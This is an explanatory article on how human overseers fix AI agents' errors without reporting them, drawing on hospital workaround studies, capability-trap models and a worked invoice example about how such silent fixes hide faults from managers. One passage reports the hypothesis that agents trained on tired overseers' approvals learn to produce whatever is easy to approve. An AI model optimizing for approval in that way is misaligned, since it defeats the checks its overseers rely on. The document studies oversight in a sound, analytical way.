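# When human overseers repair AI agents' failures without reporting them

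## What it means to repair an agent's failure without reporting it

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps and acts through tools, for example by editing files or sending messages. Organizations that use agents commonly have a person, the overseer, who checks the work and can correct, stop or override the agent. An overseer who finds a failure will normally fix it. The repair is unreported if the overseer does not tell anyone who could keep the failure from happening again. Researchers described this habit among hospital nurses more than twenty years ago, and people who build and use AI agents have recently begun to ask whether it hides faults in the agents and weakens the supervision meant to keep them safe.

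In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a furniture maker uses an agent to enter supplier invoices in its accounts. The agent copies the supplier, date, amount and currency from each invoice into a form, which a clerk checks against the original and approves for payment. One supplier, a sawmill in Canada, bills in Canadian dollars but prints only a dollar sign next to the total, with the words "Canadian dollars" in small type at the foot of the page. The agent enters US dollars. The clerk notices, corrects the currency and approves the payment. The agent makes the same mistake on the sawmill's next two invoices, and she corrects it each time. By now she checks the currency field first. She doesn't think to mention the mistake to the colleague in IT who maintains the agent's instructions, and he has no reason to ask because he sees only approved entries.

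Adding an instruction to read the currency from the foot of the page would probably stop the misreading. This would be a process fix, a change to the agent, its instructions, its tools or the surrounding work that makes the same failure less likely to recur. Asking the sawmill to print "CAD" beside the total would also be a process fix, even though it doesn't change the agent. Without a fix, the firm relies on the clerk to correct the currency each time. If she goes on holiday and her stand-in approves the form unchanged, the firm overpays the sawmill. The misreading is then an escaped failure, one that no overseer catches and that therefore reaches the customer, the patient or the live system.

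Each of the clerk's catches is a near miss, a failure that someone caught or contained before it did harm, though not every definition would include them. PSNet's *Adverse events near misses and errors*, a primer on a US health agency's patient-safety site, first defines a near miss as an event that caused no injury "only because of chance", but then allows for early detection as well as luck. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) counts harm avoided through chance, prevention or mitigation. The narrow wording excludes the clerk's catches, since she made them by doing her job and not by luck. The wider wording is more useful here because the fault in the agent is the same whether luck or a clerk stopped it. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, as *Name it to tame it* sets it out, is stricter and requires harm, such as disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human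 rights or damage to property, so an invoice that somebody corrected before payment falls far short of it.

The clerk's only job in the process is to check. Many other overseers also use the agent themselves, like the software developer who asks a coding agent for a change and then reviews it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) focuses on people in this double role. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews about it with 17 experienced developers, who relied on shortcuts such as taking test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. For a developer like this, a repair is part of getting the work done, and there may be no colleague nearby who maintains the agent.

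### First-order and second-order problem solving

The usual names for the clerk's two options come from *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003). First-order problem solving means finishing the task at hand and leaving the cause alone. Second-order problem solving means finishing the task and also acting on the cause. Because nurses have so little spare time, Tucker and Edmondson set a very low standard for second-order problem solving and counted any behavior that called attention to the situation. The clerk would meet that standard with one sentence to her colleague in IT, even if she didn't know why the agent goes wrong.

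Many employers would also want her to stay silent. Tucker and Edmondson suggest that most managers picture the ideal employee as someone who handles any problem without bothering anyone and quietly corrects other people's errors. For an organization that wants to learn, Tucker and Edmondson would rather hire a "noisy complainer".

Tucker's *Avoiding Workarounds through Systems Design*, which answers questions left over from a 2013 web seminar, traces first-order problem solving to an older pair of terms, the single-loop and double-loop learning of the organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. According to Argyris and Schön's *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, single-loop learning changes strategies of action, or the assumptions beneath them, without changing the values they serve. Double-loop learning changes those values too. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning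 and Management Information Systems*, illustrates the difference with a thermostat. Switching the heat on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees is single-loop learning, while questioning whether 68 is the right setting would be double-loop learning.

The distinction between first-order and second-order problem solving is different from the one between single-loop and double-loop learning. In one of Argyris and Schön's examples of single-loop learning, a quality inspector tells the production engineers about a defective product, and the engineers then change the specifications or the method. By Tucker and Edmondson's test, that inspector has done second-order problem solving. The clerk would also be doing it if she spoke up and her colleague added the missing line. Double-loop learning would begin only if the firm then asked whether, say, the number of entries approved per day was a sensible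 goal for its accounts department.

On the thermostat picture, the silent correction looks like single-loop learning, since the clerk keeps returning the currency field to its proper value. On the stricter definition, it is hardly organizational learning at all, because the clerk has learned where to look but none of the firm's strategies has changed. *Organizational learning II*, which contains Argyris and Schön's chapter, describes cases like this, in which "organizations know less than their members do". If only the clerk knows where to look, the firm loses that knowledge when the clerk leaves.

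*Revitalizing double-loop learning in organizational contexts* (Caceres Auqui and Furlan, 2023) reviewed 128 studies to clear up misconceptions in the management literature about double-loop learning, a concept that people cite far more than they use. Most of what follows needs only the simpler distinction between failures that were reported to someone who could act on the cause and those that weren't.

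### What an unreported repair is not

A workaround is a way of getting past an obstacle that departs from the intended procedure. It may or may not break a safety rule, and writers disagree about how much that matters. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies, of which only 17 defined the word. Some of those definitions referred to dealing with exceptions in the flow of work, and others to bypassing formal rules. Suppose the furniture maker requires a second signature whenever anyone changes a currency field, and the clerk borrows a colleague's login to avoid the wait. Her workaround breaks a rule, but changing the field does not, because that is her job. The difference affects how one reads the evidence. Argyris observes that errors are much harder to bring to light when a person or department is going to get into trouble.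 Someone who has broken a rule may therefore keep quiet even in a team with plenty of psychological safety, the shared belief that admitting errors or raising problems will not bring punishment. If the clerk only changes the field and doesn't report it, her silence probably has some other cause, since she has broken no rule.

An unnoticed error and an unreported repair both leave no record, but they need different remedies. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked through programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct output, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, or misread evidence of it. Errors of this sort are also common among the agent failures that do come to light. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*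 (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, found that in 114 of the 152 incidents where the agent had little autonomy, the error was in a finished output that looked like a correct one. The firm needs better checking if the stand-in misses the wrong currency, but if the clerk catches it and tells nobody, the checking works and the firm needs the clerk to report the error.

Telling the agent about a failure is different. Suppose the clerk can type to the agent and writes that the sawmill bills in Canadian dollars, and the agent changes the entry. Depending on how the firm has set the agent up, the correction may not last beyond the session. If nothing carries over from one batch of invoices to the next, the agent will make the same mistake again. A message that corrects, rejects or reports a failure in an agent's work is called pushback. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*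 (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such messages to study 20,574 coding sessions and found that the breakdowns behind them persist across adjacent sessions in the same project. The study deliberately left out developers who silently reject the agent's output or edit the code directly, as the clerk does when she corrects an invoice entry herself without telling the agent.

A repair is unreported when only the person who made it knows about it. The distinction is not always clear, because some corrections are passed on without anyone filing a report. Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) describes workers who detect mistranslations in permit and benefit applications, and whose knowledge is then used to improve the AI models. A firm can also log the difference between what its agent drafted and what a person finally sent. If someone with the authority to act on that log reads it,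 the person who made the corrections has in effect reported them.

### The charge against the habit

tianpan.co's *Dogfooding Your Agent Is Not QA* (2026), a blog post about companies that try out agents on their own staff before customers see them, describes the problem most directly. In its example, a support lead spots a wrong refund amount in an agent's draft reply and corrects it before sending, because the fix takes eight seconds and a bug report takes eight minutes. The system logs the task as completed. The dashboard's success rate now measures the combined work of the agent and the people who repair its output, but everyone credits it to the agent. Staff also learn which requests the agent handles badly and stop making them, so failures of that type fall to zero because nobody makes those requests anymore. The figures are illustrative, and the post has no data of its own.

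There is firmer evidence that such work exists. *Patchwork*, a study of two waste-handling sites in the United States, found that frontline workers continuously calibrate, troubleshoot and repair to make up for the gap between what AI is claimed to do and what it accomplishes. Its criticism, however, is that employers undervalue this labor, which could be true even if the labor hides nothing.

The charge bundles together several claims that can come apart:

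1. *Frequency.* Overseers mostly repair failures without reporting them.
2. *Concealment.* These repairs hide systematic faults from the people who could remove them.
3. *Erosion.* The habit weakens oversight itself.

Unreported repairs could be frequent without concealing anything. If the colleague in IT looks through the clerk's edits every Friday, her silence does the firm no harm. Concealment also requires a systematic fault, one with a lasting cause that will produce the same failure again. If the agent got an entry wrong because of a coffee stain on one scanned invoice, correcting it hides nothing worth finding.

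The erosion claim is the hardest to make precise. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": long use of automated systems erodes the vigilance and skill needed to catch errors. One part of this is automation complacency, checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants because it is usually right. They also suggest a possible feedback loop, in which developers train agents on user approvals, tired overseers approve too readily, and the agents learn to produce whatever is easy to approve. Theirs is a position paper, and the loop is a hypothesis. The larger difficulty is that the argument applies to oversight whether or not failures are reported. A clerk who reported every misreading would still check the same forms all day, and a clerk who repairs by hand at least keeps in practice. For *unreported* repair to weaken oversight, the failure to report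 must itself have some effect. Perhaps the fault stays in place and takes up attention the clerk would otherwise have for new failures. Or perhaps managers take the clean record as a reason to check less.

Much can be said in the clerk's defense, since an overseer's job is to catch and correct errors. The EU AI Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, requires that overseers be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs, and intervene in, reverse, override or disregard what the system does. The clerk does all of this, and the sawmill gets the right sum. Tucker reports that when she presents her research, people usually object that she makes workarounds sound bad when they may get patients the care they need. Debono and colleagues record both the view that workarounds are "localised acts of resilience" and the view that they mask deficiencies.

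Not every failure is worth a process fix, either. Someone has to read the report, find the cause, change the instruction and check that the change hasn't caused errors in reading other invoices. Argyris describes how organizations ration this kind of effort through management by exception. Managers cannot take in everything, so they set standards with tolerances for error and step in only when performance falls outside them. Gaps in what managers know are part of the design. Seen this way, the arrangement is working as intended when the clerk handles small problems without reporting them.

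This seems right for scattered, one-off failures, but it is less convincing for the currency field. Management by exception depends on managers seeing exceptions, and Argyris himself notes that the information people use close to the work leads them to correct errors before they become exceptional. A fault that someone always repairs may never exceed the tolerance. The clerk then decides by default that it isn't worth fixing, though she sees only her own corrections. A colleague may be making the same ones on invoices from a different Canadian supplier. Each could be right that her own share is trivial, but neither is in a position to know the total. Whether such repairs need reporting therefore depends largely on how many of the failures share a cause, and on whether anyone who could remove that cause has another way of finding out about it.

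Several kinds of evidence bear on this, and much of the best does not involve AI agents. Theory can show how repairs might let a fault persist, and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. Observers who followed nurses through their shifts saw how people actually respond to failures, though the nurses were not supervising machines. Experiments can isolate a cause, such as fear of blame or a long spell of monitoring, but they use artificial tasks. Reporting records mean little until someone compares them with an independent count of failures to see how many went unreported. Accident investigations can reconstruct earlier recoveries in detail, but they usually begin after something has gone badly wrong, so they seldom cover repairs that no accident followed. Logs of sessions with coding agents come closest to the subject and record corrections as people make them, except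 for those made outside the conversation. Surveys and interviews can cover those too, along with people's reasons, to the extent that people remember and admit them. The nearest thing to a direct test comes from workplaces that have tried to turn repairs into process fixes, because if the repairs were concealing faults, acting on reports of them ought to make the failures rarer.

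## Theory: how repairing failures can keep them coming

Tucker and Edmondson drew a cause-and-effect diagram to explain how a hospital full of capable nurses can keep having the same problems. In the diagram, an obstacle prompts a repair, and the repair brings relief. For example, a night nurse on a cancer ward runs out of clean linen and cannot change her patients' beds, so she takes some from another unit's stock and carries on. In system dynamics, the study of feedback in organizations and other systems, this is a balancing loop, a chain of effects that counteracts whatever set it off.

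The repair solves the immediate problem but makes the nurse less likely to deal with its cause. The walk takes time that she could have spent finding out why the linen ran out. Nurses told Tucker and Edmondson that they enjoyed overcoming obstacles on their own, and someone who takes pride in managing alone has less reason to involve anyone else. Burnout comes later, so the diagram marks that arrow with a delay. Frustration and tiredness build up until the nurse has little energy for anything beyond her own patients. Meanwhile the cause remains and produces the next shortage. The repair may even produce one itself, since this nurse took several sets of linen that the other unit had presumably meant to use.

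Tucker and Edmondson call the result an illusory equilibrium. Nurses remove obstacles as they appear, so the ward seems stressful but more or less in balance. The balance depends on effort that the nurses can't keep up indefinitely. The diagram also includes influences that counteract this pattern, such as managers who spend time on the ward, psychological safety, and an organization that acts on what it hears. People give up when nobody acts. One nurse recalled that her colleagues had stopped suggesting changes because no one seemed to listen.

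The diagram has arrows and plus and minus signs but no quantities, so the strength of each link is a matter of judgment. Some links look weak for a person overseeing an AI agent. Correcting a currency field takes the furniture maker's clerk very little time and is unlikely to burn her out, though a developer who spends whole afternoons repairing an agent's code may be closer to the nurse's position. The clerk also has to find the wrong currency before she can repair it, because it doesn't interrupt anyone's work the way missing linen interrupts the nurse's. The simplest link carries over best, which is that correcting the error removes the obstacle that would be most likely to make anyone ask about the cause.

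Morrison (2009), in *The Problem with Workarounds is that They Work*, built a theory around that link during 20 months of fieldwork at a plant that makes engines for recreational vehicles. Production workers there suggested improvements, each of which created a job for the maintenance staff and engineers, who soon had more jobs than they could do. The backlog put pressure on managers to assign more people, and on the maintenance staff and engineers to find workarounds, such as doing a job alone because involving the production workers took longer. Either response shrinks the backlog, so a successful workaround also eases the pressure on managers to find more staff. In a later version of the paper, Morrison describes workarounds as both a solution and "a mask of the underlying system weakness".

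The clerk's corrections take the pressure off her colleague in IT in the same way. If the firm had overpaid the sawmill three times, someone would have asked him to look at the agent. But managers at the engine plant did not act on the staff shortage even though workers and union officials told them about it again and again. An organization can hear about a fault and still not fix it, as long as the people closest to it are coping.

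### The capability trap

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) applies similar reasoning to whole companies, drawing on more than a dozen case studies in industries from oil to telecommunications. In its model, the output of a process depends on how many hours people work and on capability, meaning how much each hour yields. Working 20 percent longer may raise output by 20 percent, but only while the overtime lasts. An hour spent improving the process can raise the yield of every later hour.

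Production and improvement compete for hours in the same working week. When a manager wants more output, people first cut their breaks and stay late. Once they have no more hours to give, they skip maintenance, training and the investigation of faults. Output rises at once because capability takes time to decay. Repenning and Sterman describe a "grace period" in which supervisors who postpone maintenance get more output at lower cost. Then the machines begin to fail, output drops, and the manager asks for still more effort, which leaves even less time for maintenance. This cycle is called the capability trap. In their simulations, working harder improves performance at first but worsens it later, while investing in improvement does the reverse. At an oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months of an improvement program that later paid for itself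 many times over.

Managers caught in the trap tend to overestimate how much pressure on staff achieves. Repenning and Sterman imagine a manager who believes that the staff are slacking and presses each of them for six more productive hours a week. Each worker finds two of the hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and takes the other four from improvement work. The manager sees the six extra hours but not the lost improvement work, and so overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. The better the staff hide their shortcuts, the more convinced the manager becomes that the pressure worked. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress review the "liars' club", because everyone hid known defects in the hope that somebody else's would come out first.

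Something similar could happen at the furniture maker. If the manager doubles the number of invoices the clerk handles, the clerk may keep up by no longer mentioning the agent's mistakes, and the manager will see only that approvals have doubled. It is less clear how fast the agent's work would then deteriorate. Software doesn't wear out like a pump, although instructions that suited last year's invoices may fail when suppliers redesign their forms. The AI's developer may also release a better version, which would raise capability without anyone at the furniture maker working to improve it. Repenning and Sterman's model doesn't include this kind of outside improvement.

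### What managers see

Some simple arithmetic shows how far a manager's view can depart from the facts. Let p be the share of the agent's outputs that contain a failure, c the share of those failures that overseers catch, and r the share of caught failures that they report. Assume that every escaped failure comes to light sooner or later. The manager then learns of the share 1 − c that escapes and of the share cr that overseers catch and report. As a proportion of all outputs, the visible failure rate is

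p[(1 − c) + cr]

In an illustrative case, the invoice agent gets 4 percent of invoices wrong, and the clerk catches 90 percent of the errors and reports 7 percent of those she catches. The 7 percent is borrowed from Tucker and Edmondson's count of how often nurses drew attention to a problem. Out of 1,000 invoices, 40 are wrong. The clerk misses 4 and catches 36, of which she reports about 2.5. The manager therefore hears of about 6.5 failures, and the other 33 or so leave no trace. Similarly, Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick describe hospital safety in *Doing No Harm* as a "dynamic non-event" and note that administrators don't necessarily keep track of the patients who didn't fall.

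Now suppose the clerk becomes more careful and catches 99 percent of the errors. The visible figure drops to about 3.2 per 1,000. A manager who mistook this for the agent's failure rate would conclude that the agent had become twice as good, although only the clerk has changed. The manager might well send her more work because of this record. If the weekly volume grows from 1,000 invoices to 2,000 and she can now catch only half the errors, she misses 40 a week. With 1,000 invoices, she missed 4 a week when she caught 90 percent of the errors and fewer than one when she caught 99 percent.

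| Catch rate | Real failures per 1,000 invoices | Caught and reported | Escaped | Visible to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 40 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 40 | 1.4 | 20.0 | 21.4 |

When the visible rate jumps to 21.4, the manager may blame the agent for getting worse, though its error rate hasn't changed. If the clerk reported everything she caught, r would be 1 and the visible rate would equal p, whatever her catch rate. Without nearly full reporting or an independent check, a manager can't tell whether a low visible rate is due to a reliable agent or to a clerk who repairs its errors without reporting them.

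This result depends on the assumption about escaped failures. The sawmill might not notice an overpayment, or might keep quiet about it. If only a share s of escaped failures comes to light, the visible rate becomes p[s(1 − c) + cr], and catching more failures lowers it only when s is larger than r. A careful overseer therefore makes the agent look better than it is where customers complain about nearly every mistake. But if escaped failures are as hard to see as silent repairs, the overseer's care hardly changes the visible rate. With s and r both at 7 percent, for example, the manager would hear of 2.8 failures per 1,000 invoices whether the clerk caught every error or none.

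A low reporting rate doesn't necessarily keep a fault secret. Suppose all 36 misreadings the clerk catches in a week have the same cause, and she has an independent 7 percent chance of reporting each one. She then has about a 93 percent chance of reporting at least one that week. For the fault to stay hidden, her decisions have to be linked, so that if she doesn't report the first misreading, she doesn't report the next 35. This is plausible for one person doing one job. But even if she reports some, her colleague in IT will hear of only two or three of the 36 misreadings she corrected, and he may give the fault a lower priority as a result.

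### How oversight itself could weaken

In the example, the clerk's catch rate fell because her workload grew. An overseer's skill or attention might also decline for other reasons, though several of them don't apply to someone who is busy repairing failures.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for anything abnormal and take over when it happens. But skills deteriorate without use, and the operator has to take over just when the process is behaving oddly and calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening.

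Most of this concerns people with too little to do. Bainbridge points out that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work, and that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most operator training. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for this idea, credited to Singh and colleagues. Suppose people gain skill by working through cases on which the AI fails and lose it on cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work a share γ/(φπ + γ) of all cases themselves, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the rate of learning and γ the rate of forgetting. If learning and forgetting are equally fast, people must work 83 percent of cases when the AI fails on one in five, and 96 percent when it fails on one in 25.

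By this reasoning, the clerk's 36 corrections a week give her useful but narrow practice. She is getting very quick at correcting currencies, but Bainbridge doubted that practice in recognizing known faults prepares anyone for unknown ones. Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic controls can "camouflage" a failing system by compensating for each change, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control, and therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An overseer who corrects an agent's work without reporting it compensates by hand, and anyone who looks only at the finished work will miss the trend in the same way.

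Vaughan's *System Effects* describes people who do notice failures. For years before the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia were lost, NASA engineers saw damage to the booster rockets' seals and debris from the foam insulation. Vaughan calls what followed the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from expected performance as normal. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage followed one with damage, and the engineers concluded that they had solved the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely. Eventually the damage became so routine that it seemed to show the shuttle was performing as predicted. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers used heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and because their repeated fixes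 seemed to work, NASA came to regard the risk as acceptable.

The clerk could easily come to accept the agent's errors in the same way. After a few months, she may expect the wrong currency on invoices from Canadian suppliers and see a week without that error as progress. If the agent then enters another supplier's bank details, she may correct them as one more quirk. Unlike at the furniture maker, though, everyone at NASA knew about the seals and the foam, so Vaughan rules out individuals hiding bad news as the explanation. She points instead to "structural secrecy", in which senior officials depended for their information on the project groups that had already judged the damage safe to fly with. Reporting can do little to counter normalization if senior staff receive reports only through people who no longer see the problem as a concern.

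*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the companies building AI are drifting in this way. One of its historical cases is closer to the clerk's. According to the paper, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant dealt with routine anomalies informally and without systematic reporting before the 1979 accident, because nobody could treat every anomaly as a potential crisis. The paper concedes that its cases show how such drift works, but not how often it ends in failure. Operators at other plants may have had the same habits without an accident that prompted an investigation.

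Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School treat vigilance as something an employer has to pay for. In their model, summarized in Wharton Human AI Research's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. To see why, suppose that checking an invoice takes ten cents' worth of the clerk's effort and that she catches any error she checks for. The firm can't watch her check, so it pays a bonus for every invoice that turns out right. Her effort changes the outcome only when the agent has made a mistake. To make checking worth her while, the bonus must be at least $2.50 an invoice if the agent fails on 4 percent of invoices, and at least $25 if the agent improves and fails on 0.4 percent.

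Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. When pay is linear in accuracy, the amount needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Under more elaborate schemes that still base pay on accuracy alone, the amount also grows without limit as p approaches zero, although the minimum they derive for these schemes rises more slowly. They propose planting errors among the tasks and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI really fails. Bainbridge had considered artificially increasing the computer's failure rate and thought it a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system. Both could be right, since planted errors might keep the clerk checking but also make her trust the agent less than it deserves.

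These models cover a worker's decision whether to check the AI's work, but not what she does after finding an error. Pay based on accuracy rewards a silent repair as much as a reported one, since both produce a correct invoice. Yin and colleagues also assume that the worker knows how often the AI fails, but the clerk can only guess. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies workers who misjudge what the AI can do.

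These arguments are awkward for the claim that unreported repair weakens oversight. Bainbridge's operator is idle and Bastani and Cachon's worker is unmotivated because the AI seldom fails, whereas unreported repair leaves failures frequent. If the process were successfully fixed, the clerk would have little to find and would become out of practice and expensive to motivate. Wharton Human AI Research even lists a preference for less reliable AI, which keeps people more engaged, among a rational firm's possible responses. Few firms would keep a known fault in their accounts for that reason, but a firm that removes such faults will need another way to keep its overseers alert. Among these theories, support for the claim that unreported repair weakens oversight comes mainly from Vaughan's account of how people get used to faults, together with the possibility that managers will see a clean record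 and cut back on checking.

### When a fix pays for itself

At 1,000 invoices a week, the clerk makes 36 repairs. If each takes her three minutes to open the original, confirm the currency and re-enter the amount, she spends 1.8 hours a week on repairs. If her colleague in IT needs 20 hours to find the cause, change the agent's instructions and test the change, the fix will have saved her that much time after about 11 weeks. These figures are also illustrative, and they assume that the fix makes all 36 repairs unnecessary and that an hour of his time costs the same as an hour of hers.

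The answer depends heavily on how long each repair takes. At eight seconds each, like the refund correction in tianpan.co's example, 36 repairs take less than five minutes a week, and the same fix would need almost five years to save the time spent on it. But the fix would also prevent the four failures that escape each week. If each of those takes the firm two hours of phone calls and corrected payments, the fix would save 9.8 hours a week in total and recover the time spent on it in about two weeks. Tucker and Edmondson argue for fixing on similar grounds, estimating that workarounds cost a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year in lost nursing time. They don't estimate what it would cost to remove the causes.

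People sometimes leave a problem unfixed for years even when fixing it would save far more than it costs. A team at the Lima refinery ended the flaring of butane in two weeks for $5,000, saving $1.5 million a year. Some of the team had known about the flaring, and how to stop it, for eight years. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to a belief that there was no time for improvement and that such problems were beyond the team's control.

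In other cases, repair alone is the sensible choice. A failure that happens once a month takes three minutes a month to repair, so a 20-hour fix would need more than 30 years to save the time spent on it. Even when failures are frequent, they may have different causes. If all 36 repairs do, each fix saves only three minutes a week. The firm might also be about to replace the agent. If the new one arrives in two months, a fix that needs 11 weeks to save the time spent on it is too slow. Repenning and Sterman note that improvements don't last as long in organizations where products and people change quickly.

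A fix can also add faults. Suppose the new instruction, to read the currency from the foot of the page, eliminates all 40 weekly failures but causes 10 new ones, on American invoices that mention Canadian dollars in the small print. The clerk isn't looking for these and catches only half of them. Failures have fallen from 40 a week to 10, but escaped failures have risen from 4 to 5. The old fault was familiar, so the clerk knew to check the currency first. Wharton Human AI Research observes that oversight costs less when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail.

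These are reasons to leave a fault alone, but not to keep quiet about it, because the firm can't do these sums without a count of the failures. At the eight minutes tianpan.co allows for a bug report, though, writing up all 36 corrections would take the clerk 4.8 hours a week, well over twice as long as making them. Tallying the corrections by supplier and field would take her a few seconds each time, and would be enough to show that she keeps correcting the sawmill's currency.

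## Observation in hospitals: how nurses deal with failures of process

The 7 percent reporting rate in the clerk's arithmetic comes from Tucker and Edmondson, who observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for a total of 239 hours and then interviewed twelve nurses. The first hospital was going through an organizational change. They chose the other eight for their reputation for excellent nursing, to see how good hospitals handle failures. If reporting is rare even at these hospitals, it is probably no more common elsewhere, although a hospital may owe such a reputation partly to nurses who cope without complaint.

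### What nurses did about 194 failures

The observers recorded 194 failures, of which 166 were problems and 28 were errors. A problem disrupts a task because something the nurse needs is missing or something is in the way. An error is a task that somebody does wrongly or needlessly, when information already in the hospital could have prevented it. Most of the problems were simple, such as a drug that hadn't arrived or a regular meal for a diabetic patient, and 91 percent of the problems involved a breakdown in getting information or materials to the nurse.

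In 93 percent of the problems, the nurse got what she needed, went back to her patient and did nothing more. In 42 percent of the problems, nurses asked for help from someone they were close to rather than the person best equipped to correct the fault. This protected their reputation for competence and put off an unpleasant conversation with a doctor or manager. The night nurse who took linen from another unit told the researchers that "working around problems is just part of my job". Nurses at other hospitals said they often had a taxi bring linen from an off-site laundry when they ran out.

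One of the exceptions began when an inexperienced nurse from intensive care brought a sleeping two-year-old to the cancer ward. She left him in his intensive-care bed, even though the ward's own nurse protested that these specialized beds had to go back. She seems to have thought it worse to move a sleeping child than to leave the bed behind. Half an hour later the manager of intensive care phoned to ask for the bed. The cancer nurse could have returned it without comment, but she called the manager and explained what had happened, so that the manager could talk to the new nurse. "I don't want to get anyone in trouble," she began. Tucker and Edmondson take the apology as a sign of how far such a call went against the hospital's norms.

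The 7 percent is based on very few calls like this one. Tucker and Edmondson mention in a note that nurses contacted the source of a problem twelve times, which is 7 percent of 166. Five of the twelve were at the first hospital, a small one that accounts for a third of the observation time. With numbers this small, the true rate could easily be between 4 and 12 percent, and the uncertainty is even greater because the count includes the same nurses repeatedly. Even 12 percent would be low for such a lenient standard.

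### How often failures happened, and who knew

For Tucker and Spear's *Operational Failures and Interruptions in Hospital Nursing* (2006), Tucker followed eleven nurses at six hospitals through complete shifts and recorded what they did minute by minute. On average, a nurse met 8.4 failures in eight hours. Tucker and Spear also surveyed 520 nurses in 48 units at 21 hospitals about failures on their last shift, and asked the managers of those units how many failures their nurses met. The surveys covered only five kinds of failure. Two of the 8.4 failures Tucker observed per shift were of other kinds, so a fair comparison with the surveys has to exclude them.

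| Failures per eight-hour shift | Observer | Managers' estimate | Nurses' own count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Supplies | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Medical orders | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Equipment | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Staffing | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| All five | 6.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

The managers' estimates fit poorly with the claim that unreported repairs conceal faults. If nurses rarely reported problems, one would expect managers to guess far too low, but their guesses were closer to the observer's count than the nurses' own were. The comparison is loose, because the observer and the surveys covered different groups of nurses and only 26 percent of the people surveyed replied. Still, these managers evidently knew that things went wrong several times a shift. They may not have known the details needed to fix a fault, such as which drug was missing and why. A ward manager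 also doesn't run the pharmacy, so a fault can be well known on the ward without the people who could fix it hearing about it.

Repairs may be only part of the reason nurses lack time to deal with causes. The nurses Tucker and Spear observed spent an average of 3.1 minutes on a task before moving to another. Tucker and Spear counted 955 occasions on which a nurse postponed a task, switched between patients, changed her plans or dealt with an interruption, and traced only 45 of them to failures in the hospital's systems. The rest came from the ordinary needs of patients. Tucker and Edmondson found that nurses lost a substantial 33 minutes a shift to avoidable failures, but a nurse who got that time back would still have had a very fragmented day.

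The two studies shouldn't count as independent evidence. They number the hospitals the same way, and both list nine hours and eleven minutes of observation at Hospital 8, so at least some of the fieldwork seems to be the same.

### Three virtues that kept nurses quiet

Tucker and Edmondson reject the explanation that the nurses were lazy or didn't care. Nine of the ten nurses they watched for a whole shift stayed afterward without pay, for 45 minutes on average. One nurse woke at four in the morning, remembered something she hadn't told the colleague who took over her patients, and phoned the ward. Tucker and Edmondson instead blame three things that hospitals usually admire.

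The first is individual vigilance, the norm that each nurse should spot problems and deal with them personally. A vigilant nurse solves her own patient's problem, often by taking what she needs from somewhere else, and the observers saw nurses do this even when they met similar problems one after another. The second is unit efficiency. Nurses are expensive and scarce, so hospitals leave no slack in the schedule for finding out why the linen ran out. The third is empowerment, which means that units run without much direct help from managers. This leaves nurses alone with problems that start in departments they rarely deal with and have little standing to change, though it can sound like respect for their judgment. Of the nurses interviewed, 70 percent believed their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions on their own. One said that if she brought up anything small, her manager would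 tell her to solve it herself.

Tucker and Edmondson describe the employee whom managers traditionally consider ideal as someone who copes quietly with problems, seems never to make mistakes and is committed to the way things work. For organizations that want to learn, they recommend people who are less comfortable to have around. In addition to the noisy complainer, these include the "nosy troublemaker", who tells colleagues about their mistakes to help them learn, the "self-aware error-maker", who admits her own, and the "disruptive questioner", who keeps asking whether there is a better way. Employers hiring someone to oversee an AI agent would probably still advertise for vigilance, efficiency and independence rather than these traits.

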